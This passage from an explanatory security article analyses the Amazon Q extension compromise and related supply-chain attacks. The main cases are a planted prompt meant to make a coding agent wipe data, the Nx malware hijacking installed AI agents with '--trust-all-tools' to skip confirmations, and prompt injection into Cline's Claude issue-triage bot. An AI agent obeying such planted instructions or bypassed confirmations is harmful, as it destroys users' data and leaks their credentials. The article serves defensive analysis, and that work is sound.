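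3. Which AWS repositories were vulnerable, and for how long? Bargury said his own research pointed to more than the two that AWS had named. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) listed four more repositories with a CodeBuild weakness. That weakness was a faulty filter on who could start a build, so the list lends his suspicion some support but does not answer his question about July.
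4. AWS had GitHub delete complaints from its repositories, according to Bargury. What else did it ask GitHub to delete? AWS has not answered publicly.
5. How did AWS find the theft, and would it share its search queries so that others could look for the same thing? The CodeBuild notice advises customers to check their GitHub logs for unusual activity by CodeBuild's credentials, which gives them a place to start but no queries.

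The fourth question matters because the public evidence was disappearing as Bargury worked. The intruder's complaints and the `stability` tag were already gone when he published his timeline, and he soon reported on mbgsec that the intruder's account and repositories were gone too. The Stack wrote that AWS appeared to be removing evidence, including pull requests.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Removing the tag was sensible because it led to the file with the wiping prompt, and either GitHub or the intruder could have closed the account. Deleting the complaints is harder to explain as a safety measure, because they contained insults and no malicious code. GH Archive preserved their text, but it doesn't store the contents of commits. If the code that stole the token was in a pull request that someone has since deleted, outsiders may be unable to find it unless AWS or GitHub releases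 it.

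## What would have stopped it, and what has happened since?

Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the software security company Chainguard, blamed poor handling of credentials, especially long-lived access tokens, which stay useful to whoever steals them. "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait," he told The Stack. Nick Frichette of Datadog, which sells monitoring software, focused on the build system and advised companies to check who can submit pull requests and what automation runs on them.

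Corey Quinn was more worried about the agent. He advised treating an AI assistant like a fork bomb with a chat window (a fork bomb is a program that copies itself until the computer stalls), because it can run code, use credentials and access cloud services. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* made a related point about a similar attack a month later, that attackers can use the problem-solving ability of AI tools their victims have already installed. A malware scanner also has less to recognise in a plain-English prompt than in a list of deletion commands.

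Moore was right about how the code got in. The token theft and the commits did not depend on a language model, and the same access could have delivered an ordinary data-stealing program. The agent's main contribution was its ability to adapt to each machine. Some other arguments about agents are weaker. Any VS Code extension runs with the user's permissions, whether or not it starts an agent, and scanners could easily have searched for `--trust-all-tools` in the command that carried the planted prompt.

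### Was it prompt injection?

In a typical prompt injection, an agent reads a web page, email or file that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had written them. The attack works because language models can't reliably distinguish a user's request from other text.

Even an agent that never took orders from documents would have treated the Amazon Q prompt as coming from its user. The user had installed and trusted the extension, which tried to start the agent with the hostile instruction as its first and only request.

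*ATLAS* (2020), the US research non-profit MITRE's regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, nevertheless classifies the case as prompt injection. Its entry, AML.CS0047, divides the attack into seven steps. In the last three, the extension launches the agent, the agent receives the prompt (a step MITRE labels direct prompt injection) and then uses its tools to destroy data.

An attack is "direct" if the attacker gives the model instructions as a user would, and "indirect" if the instructions are in material the model reads. This one is closer to direct, though there was no legitimate request for the intruder to inject anything into.

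The last three steps describe the intruder's plan as if it had succeeded. MITRE wrote that the prompt caused the agent to delete files and cloud resources, but AWS said a syntax error kept the prompt from reaching the agent. MITRE's own summary, reprinted in PromptRiskDB's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, quotes AWS on that error. MITRE also rates this kind of data destruction as "realized", its level for techniques seen in real attacks. PromptRiskDB lists only two cases for this technique, this one and a demonstration by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer. Neither is a real attack in which an agent destroyed a victim's data.

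### Protecting the token and the main branch

The earliest place to stop the attack was the test build that exposed the token. AWS now strongly recommends that CodeBuild customers not run automatic builds of pull requests from people they don't trust. Under that restriction, the intruder's code would not have run until a maintainer started the build. But a maintainer could still have started it after a quick look, and the restriction doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over a trusted contributor's account. It also makes volunteers wait for test results. For public projects that want to keep automatic builds, AWS suggests running them through a different CodeBuild feature, which the memory problem did not affect.

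A read-only token would have been nearly useless to the thief, but it would not have protected any other secrets in the build environment. Read-only access is also not always practical, because CodeBuild needs permission to create the webhooks (automatic notifications) that trigger builds.

Short-lived tokens, which Moore recommended, help when time passes between the theft and the attack. If the intruder sent the pull request in late June, as they claimed, a token that expired after an hour would have been useless by 13 July. But an attacker who has prepared the commits in advance needs only a few minutes and can finish before such a token expires.

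Moore also mentioned branch protection and signed commits. Requiring an approved pull request for every change to the main branch would have blocked the downloader. The rule might not have covered the separate file with the prompt, but that file was harmless without the downloader. However, a token with administrator rights might have let the attacker approve the change or switch the protection off.

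Signing a commit requires a private key, which the intruder would not have obtained by stealing a repository token. But a signature only proves which key someone used, so if the project accepted any valid signature, the intruder could have signed the commits with their own key.

### Checking what goes into the release

If AWS had cut its release builds off from the internet, the downloader would have failed. Blocking only unfamiliar addresses would not have worked, because the file came from AWS's own repository. Blocking all access takes some effort, since most projects download other people's libraries while building and would have to collect them beforehand. The intruder could still have put the altered file directly on the main branch, but anyone reading the official source could then have found the prompt.

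If AWS had rebuilt the extension from its main branch with the production settings and compared the result with the finished package, both would have contained the wiping prompt, because the downloader was already part of the official source. To detect it, AWS would have had to compare the packaged code with the individual source files, or a production build with a trial build. The second method would have worked because, as Koi showed, the downloader ran only in production. Neither method would catch malicious code that a reviewer had already approved.

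Provenance, a signed record of which repository and build system produced a package, would not have helped either. AWS's normal release process built version 1.84.0 from AWS's own repository, so an accurate record would have made the package look legitimate.

Marketplaces have added protections since the attack. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs an alternative to Microsoft's extension marketplace called Open VSX, announced shorter-lived tokens and automatic scanning of new extensions in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). Microsoft made VS Code wait two hours before installing a new version automatically, according to The Hacker News' *VS Code Adds 2-Hour Extension Auto-Update Delay to Limit Supply Chain Attacks* (2026). That delay helps if someone finds the problem within two hours, but AWS took more than a day to replace version 1.84.0, so most automatic updates would still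 have gone ahead.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The Q command-line tool normally asked for confirmation before deleting anything, but the program that started it could turn this off. MITRE lists user confirmation among six mitigations for data destruction by agents. To work here, confirmation would have had to be controlled by a setting that only the user or an administrator could change, so that the planted code could not skip it.

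Such a setting is hard to protect from a program already running under the user's account. MITRE describes a demonstration in which a malicious script turned off the confirmation requests in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by sending it a configuration change. A company could keep the setting in a file that only administrators can edit. That would have stopped this wiper, but the intruder could have written one that deleted files without using an agent.

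Several of MITRE's other mitigations fit this case poorly. MITRE recommends giving an agent only its user's permissions, but the Q tool already worked that way. It also recommends restricting an agent's tools when the agent handles untrusted data, but the prompt would have arrived as a trusted request. Logging the agent's actions would only have helped people investigate the damage afterwards.

Tighter permissions would have been more useful. If a developer's stored AWS profiles had lacked permission to delete production servers or backups, no program using those profiles could have deleted them. The developer's local files would still have been at risk.

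### Wiz tested AWS's repairs

In July 2025 AWS added to CodeBuild a protection against memory copying, but warned that contributors' code still has "access to anything the build environment has access to".

A month later, Wiz got past the new protection in research it called CodeBreach. Wiz found four AWS repositories that used filters to let only trusted people start builds. Each filter listed the GitHub account numbers of approved maintainers but accepted any number that contained one of them, so approving 123 would also let in 91234. Wiz obtained an account with a suitable number and submitted a pull request to one of the repositories, and CodeBuild ran it.

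The researchers then took a GitHub token from the build's memory, because AWS's July protection had missed one of the processes that held it. The token let them make their own account an administrator of the repository for AWS's JavaScript SDK. The SDK is a library for calling Amazon's cloud, and AWS also uses it in the website where customers manage their accounts. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain the SDK. As administrators, the researchers could have pushed code directly to the main branch or approved any pull request.

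AWS evidently still had repositories that did not follow its own July advice about write permissions when Wiz reported the problem on 25 August.

AWS corrected the filters and revoked the token within two days, and strengthened the memory protection in September. It also checked its other open-source repositories for the same mistake, searched its logs, and found that nobody else had exploited the flaw. The faulty filters were, as AWS said, "project-specific misconfigurations" and not a problem in CodeBuild itself, but the gap in the memory protection was in CodeBuild.

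AWS also added an approval gate, which holds a pull request's build until a maintainer approves it in a comment. Wiz considers this the stronger defence, because the credentials are still in memory and a skilled attacker may find another way to read them. The gate depends on how carefully the maintainer reviews the pull request. Wiz's own pull request had fixed a real problem, but it also added an innocent-looking dependency (an outside package the project relies on) to hide Wiz's code.

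### Nx: a similar attack that did harm people

On 26 August 2025, the day after Wiz's report, attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Nx helps programmers build software and has about six million installs a week. The attack became known as s1ngularity.

In the Nx team's post-mortem, *S1ngularity*, Juri Strumpflohner explained how attackers stole the team's npm token. They opened a pull request with shell commands in its title, and an automated check ran them. This gave the attackers a GitHub token that could write to the repository, which they used to run a modified version of the publishing job and get the npm token. The maintainers' account is more detailed than Okta's, which blamed phishing, and comes from their own investigation. GitHub issues the kind of GitHub token used in this attack for a single job, but its short lifetime did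 not prevent the theft of the longer-lived npm token.

The malicious packages searched victims' computers for sensitive data, tried to use installed AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to public GitHub repositories. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, listed cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) among the targets. Upwind's *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c_ Nx Build System Supply-Chain Compromise* also listed Amazon's `q` among the AI tools. Briefly's *NPM Ecosystem Suffers Two AI-Enabled Credential Stealing Supply Chain Attacks* reported that the malware turned off the agents' confirmation requests using options such as `--trust-all-tools`.

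This time the attack did real harm, leaking more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files, according to Wiz's count, which BeyondMachines cited. It is unclear how much the agents contributed, because the malware also searched for data with an ordinary script, and Strumpflohner wrote only that it "attempted" to use the AI tools. The Nx attack shows that criminals wanted to use victims' agents, but it is weaker evidence that the agents made the theft worse.

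The packages lacked provenance, so the Nx team realised that they had not come from its normal release process. npm still let people install them, and they stayed available for about four hours. The team has since replaced its stored npm token with a direct, verified connection between GitHub and npm, and a person now has to approve each release. The team also requires approval before any outsider's code runs in its build system.

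### Poisoned releases in 2026

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, began with a weakness in another AI system. In December 2025, the Cline team set up Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming GitHub reports and allowed it to run shell commands. Anyone could submit a report, so anyone could try to give Claude instructions, which is prompt injection in the usual sense. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that an attacker could use this to tamper with stored files that the release process later loaded, and so reach the publishing tokens.

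Security researcher Adnan Khan reported a vulnerability in Cline's automation on 1 January 2026, but the developers did not act until he made it public on 9 February. They then removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw without the user's consent. The developers' advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (OSV, 2026), describes OpenClaw as legitimate software and puts the exposure at about eight hours. The lapse was still serious, because someone could have used the same token to publish harmful software. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, noted that the release lacked the provenance information included with earlier versions.

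Later that month, attackers came closer to repeating the Amazon Q attack. They stole a token for the repository of Trivy, a security scanner, and published two versions of its VS Code extension that tried to take over coding agents on users' machines. One of the agents was Kiro CLI, the new name for the Q command-line tool, according to VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*.

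Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said that in October 2026 an attacker used a stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly on the servers behind Cursor's marketplace. The copy was available for about eleven hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers, Rojas (2026) reported in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*. It gathered information about the computer and tried to open a remote connection for the attacker, Arghire (2026) reported in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*. Because the attacker bypassed Anthropic, better protection of its repository would not have helped, but a check that the copy matched Anthropic's original might have.

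### Two other routes into Amazon Q

Attackers can also target Amazon Q users without tampering with a release, for example by putting hostile instructions in a file that the assistant will read. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) confirmed that Amazon Q could run certain commands from such instructions without asking the user, if the user had a chat open and deliberately accessed the malicious file. On 17 July 2025, the same day as the poisoned version 1.84.0, AWS released the main fix, which made the assistant ask before running those commands. A second fix on 29 July covered commands that could leak data over the network.

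The other way is to put commands in a project's settings. AWS and Wiz described this flaw, CVE-2026-12957, differently. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* reported Wiz's finding that the extension acted on settings files without asking for permission, so a developer who opened a malicious project could lose cloud credentials without seeing a warning. AWS wrote in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that the user first had to trust the workspace (the open project folder) when prompted.

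Both descriptions may be correct. VS Code can ask whether a user trusts a whole folder, but agreeing to that does not necessarily mean agreeing to run a particular command hidden in the folder's settings. AWS may have counted the general prompt as consent, while Wiz was looking for a prompt about the specific command. Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and AWS released a patch on 12 May, about six weeks before it published its bulletin.
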